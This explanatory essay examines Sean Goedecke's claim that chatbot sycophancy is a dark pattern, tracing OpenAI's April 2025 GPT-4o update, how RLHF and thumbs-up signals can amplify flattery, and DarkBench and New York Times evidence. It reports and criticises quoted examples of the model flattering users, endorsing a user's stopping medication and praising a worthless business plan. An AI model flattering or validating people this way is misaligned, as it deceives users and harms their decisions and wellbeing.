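# Sean Goedecke's argument that sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"

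## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and how approval enters training

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Users of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had been joking about it for months when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in late April 2025 that made it extreme. The company withdrew the update within days. The same week, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in a blog post, *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, that constant praise keeps people talking to the product and so belongs with the manipulative interface designs known as dark patterns.

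Goedecke works in the AI industry, but not at OpenAI. According to Smashing Magazine's *Person Of The Week* (2025), he lives in Melbourne and works at GitHub on Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers.

Goedecke borrowed the term "dark pattern", which is fifteen years older than his essay. Harry Brignull (2010) proposed it to fellow designers in a July blog post, *Dark Patterns*. He observed that bad design usually comes from laziness or mistakes, but that some of it is carefully crafted by people who use their understanding of human psychology to trick users into things they would not otherwise have done. His examples included budget airlines that slipped insurance into the customer's basket, and mailing lists that demanded a long-forgotten password before anyone could unsubscribe. He left out plain scams and focused on the tricks of respectable businesses.

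Goedecke gave two other examples of dark patterns. One is a subscription that people can start in a moment but can cancel only by phone. The other is "drip pricing", in which the quoted price rises as the buyer moves through the purchase, so that some people pay more than they meant to. He argued that a model that praises its users into spending longer talking to it is the same kind of thing.

### The update and its withdrawal

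GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, was released there in May 2024, and OpenAI revised its personality from time to time without changing its name. The April revision began to reach users on 24 April and the rollout finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

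Users soon posted screenshots of less subtle sycophancy. One had told ChatGPT an obviously invented story about sacrificing three cows and two cats to save a toaster. In a reply reproduced by CNN (2025), ChatGPT said the user had made a "clear choice" that was not wrong, "just revealing". Another user wrote of having stopped taking medication and set out on a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted ChatGPT's response to a business plan for selling literal "shit on a stick". It called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". By the user's account, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into it.

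Screenshots that people choose to post are poor evidence of how often a model behaves like this. Gerken reported for the BBC, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. But the company's own description of the model was hardly milder. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

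On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted by CTV News). Late that night the company made a first fix by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets leaked copies of the old and new versions side by side. OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

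OpenAI later confirmed that the careless line in the old prompt had not caused the sycophancy, although Willison had believed for a while that it had. Other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer. The new prompt was only a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once developers have trained a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and an instruction cannot simply switch it off (The Decoder, 2025).

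On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, starting with free users. The rollback took about 24 hours. On 29 April, the company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, with most of the technical detail, followed on 2 May. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

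### Narrow and broad meanings of the word

Researchers often use "sycophancy" in a narrower sense than the users who complained that week. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines an answer as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. It measures a model's sycophancy as the average rate of agreement across a set of prompts that each contain such a belief. Mistakes on neutral questions are ordinary errors and do not count. The toaster reply does not count as sycophantic either, because the story contains no false claim to endorse. The paper notes that other researchers also include emotional validation, uncritical moral approval and praise beyond what the work deserves, which were the main complaints in April.

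OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy was of the broad kind. The Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in its version of 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update (OpenAI, 2025). The section says that the substance of a factual answer should not change with the way the user phrases the question, and that on matters of judgement the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". In one worked example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. A warm reply that admires the imagery breaks the rule because it does not mention that the poem ignores the form's traditional syllable pattern.

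### From ratings to answers

The way developers turn raw language models into assistants explains why the model described a novelty-excrement business as genius, even though its makers had written that rule.

An LLM starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model completes a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and scraps of old web pages. Developers first train the base model on examples of good answers so that it learns to respond to questions. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

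In standard RLHF, people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that people would prefer one answer to the other. In the most widely used version, an answer that scores one point higher is predicted to win about 73 per cent of comparisons. The language model then writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

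Developers also hold the model back from straying too far from where it started, since a model that chases its score without restraint can end up writing nonsense. With that restraint included, the ideal result of the training has a simple form, which Shapira and colleagues take as their starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β stands for how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, and practical algorithms only approximate the result. The formula includes an answer's score but not the reason for it. As an invented example, suppose that a model flatters in 20 per cent of its answers before this stage, and that flattering answers score one point higher than candid ones. The share of flattering answers rises to about 40 per cent with β at 1 and about 65 per cent with β at 2.

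Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with the trait carry, on average, more of this exponential weight than answers without it. Training can therefore amplify a lean towards agreement that is already in the reward, but it cannot create one. If raters tend to favour answers that side with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher. The theorem holds for any trait that can be measured in an answer, so it covers overblown praise as well as assent to false beliefs.

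Lambert treats this as part of a wider problem, over-optimization. Developers want an assistant that people find useful, but the score only approximates that, and raters working in a controlled setting only approximate the public. Raising the score makes the assistant more useful up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Lambert lists sycophancy among the common signs of over-optimization and uses the April update as his example.

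### OpenAI's diagnosis

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI defended the idea in principle, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users' feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which until then had kept sycophancy down.

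The main signal can lose influence in this way without anyone changing it. In an extension of the invented example, the main signal scores candid answers one point higher than flattering ones, while the thumbs signal scores flattering answers two points higher. If the total score is a weighted average of the two signals and β is 1, the outcome depends on the weights as follows.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Flattering answers' lead in total score | Flattering answers after training |
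|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 8% |
| One-sixth | −0.5 | 13% |
| One-third | 0 | 20% |
| Two-thirds | +1 | 40% |

In the second row, the total score still favours candour, yet the model flatters 50% more often than it would have without the clicks. So OpenAI did not have to reward flattery overall to get more of it; weakening the penalty for it was enough. The size of that change is unknown, because OpenAI did not explain in either of its posts how it weights or combines the signals.

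A click also records a user's reaction to a single answer at the moment of reading. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan does so before spending money on it, and any later disappointment doesn't affect the score. This fits OpenAI's first, vaguer explanation that it had relied on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

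OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible and agrees with the theory, but it has not been demonstrated. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". To separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the rest, someone would have to retrain the model with the changes removed one at a time. OpenAI reported no such test, and outsiders could not run one. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

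The role of memory in the sycophancy remains unsettled. Memory is the feature that lets ChatGPT keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. The update changed how memory worked, and OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

The other question is how new this use of the clicks was. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used them to influence the model in this way, after collecting them for a couple of years. Goedecke went further in a note he added to his essay, concluding that the company had not used them in reinforcement learning before. Yet OpenAI's post of 29 April described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The two statements are compatible if the clicks had fed into training less directly before April and became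 a reward signal in their own right only with this update.

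## Goedecke's case that flattery follows from what AI companies want

Goedecke published his essay the day before OpenAI's first explanation came out, so he had to work from the model's behaviour, general knowledge of how companies train chatbots, and one remark by a former Microsoft executive. His argument has the following steps.

1. A dark pattern is an interface designed to trick users into doing things they would prefer not to do.
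2. A chatbot that constantly praises people gets them to spend more time talking to it.
3. They would not choose to spend that time if they knew how little the praise had to do with merit.
4. AI companies train chatbots in ways that reward praise, and competition gives them reason to go on doing so.

Sycophancy is therefore a dark pattern, and it will outlast the withdrawal of any one bad update.

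Goedecke's argument needs a third step that he never states, which is that flattery from a chatbot is a trick because it passes for an assessment. A waiter's compliments may keep a customer at the table for another drink without tricking anybody. But someone who shows ChatGPT a business plan wants to know whether the plan is any good, and "genius" looks like an answer. Goedecke also wrote that anyone who asked GPT-4o to estimate their IQ would hear 130 or 135. A user who knew that everyone got the same answer would ignore it. On this reading, the flattery is a trick even if people enjoy it.

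The second step is a factual claim, and Goedecke gave no figures for it. He conceded that only OpenAI knew how users were responding to the new personality, and that the software developers complaining on Twitter were not typical users. He thought it plausible that the average user loved it.

He has since added notes to the essay, and they make a heavier charge than the original text. In the original, RLHF had pushed models towards pleasing people "inadvertently", and he kept the word "deliberately" for companies' efforts to win public rankings. Extra time spent talking was an effect of flattery, and something that companies might one day train for. Some readers on the forum Hacker News then objected that nobody had intended the flattery. Goedecke replied in a note that dark patterns can be accidental, and that sycophancy is anyway "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks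 and user retention". Retention was not among the causes he had originally listed, and the note offers no evidence for it. (Another late addition names a second, milder dark pattern, the habit of ending an answer with a teaser for something else the chatbot could do.)

### Clicks and votes

Goedecke first attributes sycophancy to RLHF. He says the ratings come from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that flattery and showy rhetoric earn a thumbs-up just as accuracy and sticking to the question do.

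That is sound as a general account of training on approval, but shakier as a description of what OpenAI had been doing. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the key ratings in RLHF come from people called AI trainers, who compare ChatGPT's answers with each other. Trainers and users may not be equally swayed by praise. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially if that person is the user. Users who click thumbs-up are nearly always judging a reply to themselves, whereas a trainer reading a reply to a stranger's business plan has no stake in hearing that the plan is brilliant.

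It therefore matters whether OpenAI was training on users' clicks before April 2025. Goedecke wrote in his note that it was not, and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, held the same view, as did the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. However, some evidence that it was predates OpenAI's first post. OpenAI's page on GPT-4, a model from 2023, mentions "feedback submitted by ChatGPT users" among the human feedback that improved the model's behaviour, but doesn't specify the kind of feedback or the stage of training.

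If Goedecke is right that OpenAI began rewarding clicks only in April, clicks cannot explain the earlier sycophancy that people had, in his words, been making fun of "for months". Something else must have produced it, perhaps the trainers' own liking for agreeable answers. April would then look much like a test of his theory, because flattery rose sharply when OpenAI began rewarding clicks, though other changes were made at the same time. If OpenAI had been rewarding clicks all along, his history holds, but the April increase is harder to explain. It would have to come from a change in how much the clicks counted, or from something unrelated to them. Goedecke's note therefore undercuts his essay's description of how the earlier models learned to flatter, but he left both in place.

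Part of his argument holds either way, because user feedback can shape a chatbot without being used to train it. Before a release, OpenAI tests the candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If users like flattery, a company that keeps releasing whichever version they like best will drift towards it.

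Goedecke's next cause is the arena benchmark, a public ranking of models based on votes by users who compare two anonymous answers. He thinks pleasing people used to be a side effect of training, but that companies now train for it deliberately to win votes. He cites no example. Lambert points to research led by Cohere Labs on how companies may have exploited weak transparency at LMArena, which runs such a ranking, to raise their scores. That is evidence that companies badly want the votes, but not that any of them added flattery to get them. OpenAI doesn't mention public rankings in its description of its pre-launch checks.

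Arena votes also fit poorly with the claim about time. A voter picks between two anonymous answers and may never use the winning model again. The comparison with dark patterns depends on whether people stay longer or come back the next day, but arena votes and thumbs-up ratings only measure how much someone liked an answer.

### The remark about memory

Goedecke drew what he called the "most immediate" reason from a Twitter post by Mikhail Parakhin. Parakhin wrote that when his team first released a memory feature, they meant to let users see and edit the profiles the system had built of them. But users were "ridiculously sensitive". They denied having narcissistic tendencies when told they had them, and the team had to hide the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he added. Goedecke called this a "shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider".

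According to GeekWire, Parakhin spent five years at Microsoft leading work on AI and on products including the Bing search engine, then left in 2024 and became chief technology officer of the e-commerce company Shopify. Willison (2025) reproduced the first part of the remark with the label "talking about Bing". The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* presented it as a remark about ChatGPT, but the article also placed Parakhin at Spotify instead of Shopify. It quotes more of the thread, in which Parakhin remembered fighting "with my team" at Microsoft over the profiles until they showed him his own, which "triggered me something awful".

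So the remark is good first-hand evidence that people took offence at what Bing's memory recorded about them, and that Microsoft hid it. But if the sentence beginning "Hence" refers to the ChatGPT update that people were complaining about that week, Parakhin was explaining another company's decision from outside. He may have heard something about it, since Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner, but he does not claim to have. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions offended users. The remark shows that a company could have this motive for training a chatbot to flatter, but not that OpenAI acted on it.

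The mechanism would explain why people with nothing in memory were flattered too. A chatbot that remembers its users has more material for criticizing them. Users resent the criticism, so the company trains the model to be kind. Turning memory off does not undo that training, and Parakhin said that keeping a second, franker model was "too expensive", so all users get the kind one.

Goedecke tried to check Parakhin's premise that an untrained model with a memory would be harsh. He had heard that o3, another OpenAI model of the time, could read his stored memories but had not gone through the same training in flattery, so he asked it to criticize his personality. The result did not impress him. Most of the complaints were about how he talked to chatbots, such as fussing over nuances or changing the subject abruptly. He guessed that o3 would have been more cutting with someone who used ChatGPT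 as a therapist. MIT's later *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports the opposite effect. Of the kinds of context tested on five models, a condensed user profile in memory raised agreeableness most. This doesn't refute Parakhin, because companies had presumably trained those models to be tactful already. But the evidence for his premise is still mostly what he saw at Bing.

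### Three predictions

Goedecke was more worried about what would follow the April update than about the update itself. He thought people objected to the flattery only because it was heavy enough to break the illusion, at least for "jaded" engineers. He expected the companies to tone the flattery down and then get better at it.

Esben Kran, the founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat much the same. He feared that OpenAI, having admitted the mistake, might make sure sycophancy was "more competently developed" and bring it back "without the public noticing". Kran's version involves some concealment by the company, but Goedecke's doesn't require any, because a company that keeps whatever users approve of will drop only the flattery they notice.

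Kran also led the work on DarkBench, a test of 14 models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and its results complicate both warnings. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy among the models tested. OpenAI had the same commercial reasons to flatter when it made that version of the model as it had in April, so those reasons alone don't determine how much a model flatters. DarkBench also scores sycophancy separately from "user retention", defined as attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. Goedecke treats flattery as a means of retention, and scoring the two separately could show whether they rise and fall together.

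His second prediction is based on short-video feeds. People open TikTok for one clip and end up watching for an hour because the company has tuned its recommendations to keep them watching. Goedecke asked what would happen if a company did this with a chatbot's personality, testing variants on users and training the model on whatever kept them talking. He thought Character.ai, a site where people make and share their own chatbots, might offer a preview. Its heaviest users, he wrote, spent more than ten hours a day in role-play.

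A video feed shows more advertisements the longer people watch, but a subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for an extra hour pays nothing more and uses more computing power. Lambert notes this conflict but adds that OpenAI must still protect ChatGPT's heavy use, because that is its biggest advantage over its rivals. A subscription business has more reason to want people back every day than to want them there for hours. Advertising would change that, and Kran expected sycophancy to grow as chatbots took on advertising and shopping.

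Goedecke's last prediction is that flattered users will return to the chatbot for comfort when the world disappoints them, and be drawn in further. Someone might publish the "groundbreaking" blog post and find that nobody reads it, or leave a partner who never seemed as understanding as the chatbot and end up hurt. Goedecke compared this to churches that send new converts out to knock on doors, knowing that rude householders will drive them back to the congregation. He could even imagine a model setting its users up to fail because failure brought them back, and he expected realistic voice and video to make users still more likely to return.

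This is the most original part of the essay and the least supported. A person whose business fails after a chatbot praised it might just as well blame the chatbot and cancel the subscription. The churches' trick, if it works, does so because the householders are rude and the congregation made no promises about them, whereas the chatbot made a promise that turned out to be false. Finding out which reaction is more common would require following users for months. If disappointed users leave, flattery is bad business in the long run and the incentive Goedecke describes is weaker than he thinks.

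### Companions and regulation

A few months later, in *The case for regulating AI companions*, Goedecke tried to explain why some models flatter more than others. At the time, ChatGPT offered GPT-4o as its free default and o3 as the stronger model for those who knew to pick it. He found GPT-4o far more sycophantic and attributed this to the models' different audiences. He thought newcomers and people who want to chat enjoy a supportive personality, while professionals who want help with code or research find it annoying. For the same reason, he expected less flattery from Anthropic and Google, whose users he took to be mainly developers.

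GPT-4o and o3 differ in more than their customers. Companies train reasoning models such as o3 largely on problems with checkable answers, where flattery doesn't improve the score, so o3 might have turned out blunter whoever it was for. Goedecke's sample was also tiny, since he had sent GPT-4o "maybe two messages" that year. The evidence on his forecast about Anthropic is mixed. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9 per cent of the conversations in which people asked its model, Claude, for personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent when they asked about relationships and 38 per cent when they asked about spirituality. Without matching figures for ChatGPT, these results can't show which company's model is more sycophantic. They do suggest that sycophancy depends heavily on the subject of the conversation, even in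 a model from a company that sells mainly to developers.

Goedecke seems to suggest both that OpenAI intended the sycophancy and that it didn't. He writes of GPT-4o's more sycophantic personality, "I don't think it's a mistake." Later, he contrasts OpenAI, whose incentives were pulling it towards sycophancy "accidentally", with xAI, which was courting lonely users "on purpose" and had just added flirtatious "companions" to its chatbot Grok.

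The two statements fit together if "accidentally" describes how the flattery began and "not a mistake" describes why it stayed. Goedecke argues that nobody designs a model's behaviour in detail, and that corporations, like models, drift towards whatever brings rewards, including things that none of their employees would choose to do. OpenAI could have made GPT-4o flattering by accident, seen that this suited a mass audience, and corrected it only as much as the public outcry required. This position is coherent and more careful than "largely deliberate", but it requires that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was still flattering people after the April rollback and chose to accept it. Goedecke infers this from the incentives and does not document it.

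Goedecke argues that where competition rewards every company for harming its customers, governments have to step in, as they do by setting building codes and regulating poisonous chemicals that make production cheaper. His argument doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. It does depend on companies racing each other, and he admits he is "just guessing" that OpenAI would follow xAI into AI companions if they made money. He had earlier assumed, wrongly, that no major AI company would enter that market. He wants governments to regulate product development, not AI research, but he doesn't propose a rule.

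### Flattery by disagreement

In *Advanced AI sycophancy* (2026), Goedecke returned to his prediction that flattery would become subtler and suggested that it had come true for people like himself, clever professionals who cringe at open praise. They enjoy an objection that sounds rigorous but that they can answer by clarifying their idea, much more than they would enjoy a devastating criticism.

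His evidence is thin. Besides an illustration by someone called Theia, he offers his experience with his own drafts. When an argument ran from A to B to C, the model would suggest starting with B. If he made the change and showed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, it would sometimes recommend going back to A, B, C. This shows that the advice was not tracking the quality of the draft. But a model that always suggests something when a user asks for comments would behave the same way, even if it had no tendency to flatter.

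The idea also risks being unfalsifiable, because if praise and disagreement both count as flattery, no behaviour could be evidence against it. Existing measures do little to solve this. Anthropic's classifier treats a willingness to push back as a sign that the model is not being sycophantic, so a model that flattered through feeble objections could score well on that measure.

Flattery, unlike plain bad criticism, changes with the person. To test for it, a researcher could plant one fatal flaw and several trivial ones in a set of essays, then submit each essay several times with different user profiles in the model's memory: a beginner, a proud expert who claims to welcome tough criticism, and no profile at all. MIT's finding about stored profiles suggests that the profile is the right thing to vary. If Goedecke is right, the proud expert should get plenty of objections but hear about the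 fatal flaw less often than the user with no profile, and the model should give way sooner when the expert answers back. If the model misses the flaw equally often for everyone, the problem is poor criticism rather than flattery.

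## Was the flattery an accident, and does a dark pattern need intent?

Commenters on Hacker News told Goedecke that nobody had designed the flattery, and they had a good case. OpenAI wrote that the model had behaved "in ways that were not intended". The company's rules forbade sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. The outcry gave it a reason to act, but a company that had built in flattery to keep customers might have toned it down quietly instead of publishing two accounts of what had gone wrong.

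OpenAI went further in August 2025, writing in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." The company said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions that same day.

Goedecke replied to the commenters that the term "dark pattern" can apply to something accidental, and that people at OpenAI created this one largely on purpose.

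### How much intent the definitions require

Brignull reserved the term "dark pattern" for designs carefully crafted to trick people. Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) is slightly less strict. It covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. A designer can do that knowingly without having planned it, for example by discovering that a page misleads customers and leaving it up.

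Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do not require intent. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, they define an LLM dark pattern as a manipulative or deceptive strategy, "whether intentional or emergent", that steers people towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Because it is often unclear whether a model's makers intended a behaviour, they look at its effect on users instead. One of their examples is flattery that arises as a by-product of RLHF.

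Goedecke is right under that definition, but only because the definition settles the matter. It is also very broad. Good advice steers people towards things they might not otherwise do, so only the words "manipulative or deceptive" separate it from a dark pattern, and those words ordinarily imply intent. Shi and colleagues give a better definition elsewhere in the paper, where the defining property is that the model predictably moves users away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests, whether or not anyone intends it.

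Lawmakers mostly agree with Goedecke that a dark pattern doesn't need intent. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote in *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024), "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." In the European Union's Digital Services Act, *DSA Recital 67* covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". California's rule is about choices over personal data and the European one is about online platforms, and neither is aimed at flattery.

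California's detailed regulation, which Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces, is more useful here because it covers accidents. Intent is a factor but is not decisive. If a business never meant to impair people's choices but "knows of and does not remedy" an interface that does so, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business.

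### The broken button

Goedecke gives the example of his own product, AutoDeck. If its "unsubscribe" button breaks, he writes, the user doesn't care whether he broke it deliberately.

That is true for the user, who pays for another month either way. But when the cancellation process first breaks, most people would call it a bug. They would change their minds if the person responsible heard about it, noticed that cancellations had fallen, and left it broken. California's regulation draws the line in much the same place.

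The example also makes his case look weaker than it is, because flattery in chatbots, unlike a broken button, does not arise at random. Suppose a company tries out twenty cancellation pages on its customers and keeps the one that produces the fewest cancellations, without asking why it does so well. The button on that page happens to be broken. Nobody designed the fault or knows about it, but customers ended up with it because the company was selecting for fewer cancellations, which is what a broken button produces. Training on approval and choosing between models by their popularity can produce flattery in the same way, so neither "accident" nor "design" describes it well.

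The comparison fails when we consider how to fix the problem, because a button either works or doesn't, whereas a chatbot needs some warmth and nobody can say exactly how much is too much.

### Flattery that people like

Goedecke's definition also requires that users end up doing things they would prefer not to do. Flattery meets this condition less clearly than drip pricing does, because plenty of people like praise and hardly anyone wants drip pricing.

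Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people and showed them 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to compare. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation. Participants readily objected to baseless agreement, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot manners, especially when they were concentrating on a task or trusted the AI's judgement over their own. Most people resisted the manipulations they recognized as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them, finding them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

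All the participants were under 30 and judged sample conversations. People may find it harder to notice flattery of their own work, so the study could well understate how often users miss it.

Goedecke's account fits users who don't notice the flattery, since they can mistake it for an honest assessment, but not those who notice it and like it, since nobody has tricked them. Some admirers of GPT-4o may be in the second group. Goedecke mentions the "#keep4o" movement, which protested against the model's removal when its flattery was already notorious, though an admirer might have believed that the praise was deserved in his own case. So, unlike a hidden fee, the same sentence from a chatbot can be a trick on one user and a service to another.

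One way around this is to drop the requirement that a dark pattern trick people. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice*, an article on European law, argues that "hyper-engaging" dark patterns should be unlawful. These are addictive designs that use data analytics and people's behavioural traits to keep them on a service longer. On this view, it matters less whether people enjoy that time. But the argument against flattery then depends entirely on whether it makes people stay longer.

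### Whether it was the first

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had already listed sycophancy as one of six LLM dark patterns in March 2025, a month before Goedecke called it the first. The others were bias towards the developer's own brand, user retention, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user has asked the model to rephrase or summarize.

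Sycophancy was the least common of the six behaviours that Kran and colleagues tested. They gave each model 660 prompts written to provoke them. On average, sneaking appeared in 79 per cent of the relevant conversations, user retention in 77 per cent and sycophancy in 13 per cent. However, they define sycophancy as dishonesty that reinforces what the user already believes, such as encouraging climate scepticism in someone who reads sceptical articles. Gushing over a business plan is closer to their "user retention", which includes a chatbot "ingratiating itself with the user". The 13 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often models do what Goedecke was complaining about.

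In the published test results, GPT-4o scored 16 per cent for sycophancy, slightly above average, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 1 per cent and Mistral 7B scored 32 per cent. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because companies that all wanted users produced models with such different rates.

The results also give some support to Goedecke's assumption that flattery and retention go together. Across the 14 models, sycophancy and retention rates have a correlation of about 0.58. But several of the models come from the same companies, and Claude 3 Opus had the lowest sycophancy rate but a retention score of 84 per cent. A high retention score also does not show that users stayed.

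Sycophancy may have been the first LLM dark pattern to cause a public scandal. Nothing else in Goedecke's argument depends on the word "first".

### How OpenAI chose the April version

Saying that OpenAI flattered its users deliberately could mean that it set out to flatter them, that it chose a flattering model for its popularity and overrode warnings, or just that it failed to check for flattery. The evidence is much stronger for some of these accusations than for others.

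Most of it comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, the company's usual trials on a small number of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

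By April 2025, the rate at which people came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023, which he called "controversial at the time" because researchers there did not see why usage mattered. In its own account of the tests, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" but doesn't say what they were.

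Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it was off because its replies did too much to validate users and prolong the conversation. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers who had heard the word "sycophancy" from their own experts would have known much more than managers who had heard only that something felt wrong.

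None of this shows that OpenAI set out to flatter anyone. It did want a warm chatbot, and its Model Behavior team had spent years turning what the Times calls a "prudent robot" into an empathetic friend. But the people most closely involved in designing the personality were the ones who objected to HH.

The charge that OpenAI put popularity ahead of warnings is much stronger, and the company concedes most of it. It let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts, and later described that as "the wrong call". The Times provides evidence for the link to retention, which Goedecke had asserted without any. But the test could not show why people came back to HH, because any of the update's other improvements might have been the reason.

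OpenAI also admits that it had no launch test for sycophancy in GPT-4o, though it had been discussing the risk "for a while". Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. This looks like neglect. Calling it deliberate ignorance, in the sense of California's regulation, would require evidence that somebody at OpenAI preferred not to know, but the Times reports that work on such tests was already under way.

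### After the rollback

The clearest evidence that OpenAI knowingly left flattery in its product is its decision to go back to GG, the version from late March. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

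Goedecke suspected, based on OpenAI's incentives, that the company knew GPT-4o was still flattering people, and reporting now supports him. But the motive is different. On this evidence, OpenAI tolerated the flattery to keep a more capable model, not because it wanted the flattery itself. That is closer to California's case of a business that knows of a problem and does not remedy it than to Brignull's case of someone who carefully tricks users.

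In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Both decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI would do anything to keep people talking.

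But in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A model like HH would have helped to meet that target, but the target wasn't an order to flatter, since a faster or more useful product can also attract more daily users.

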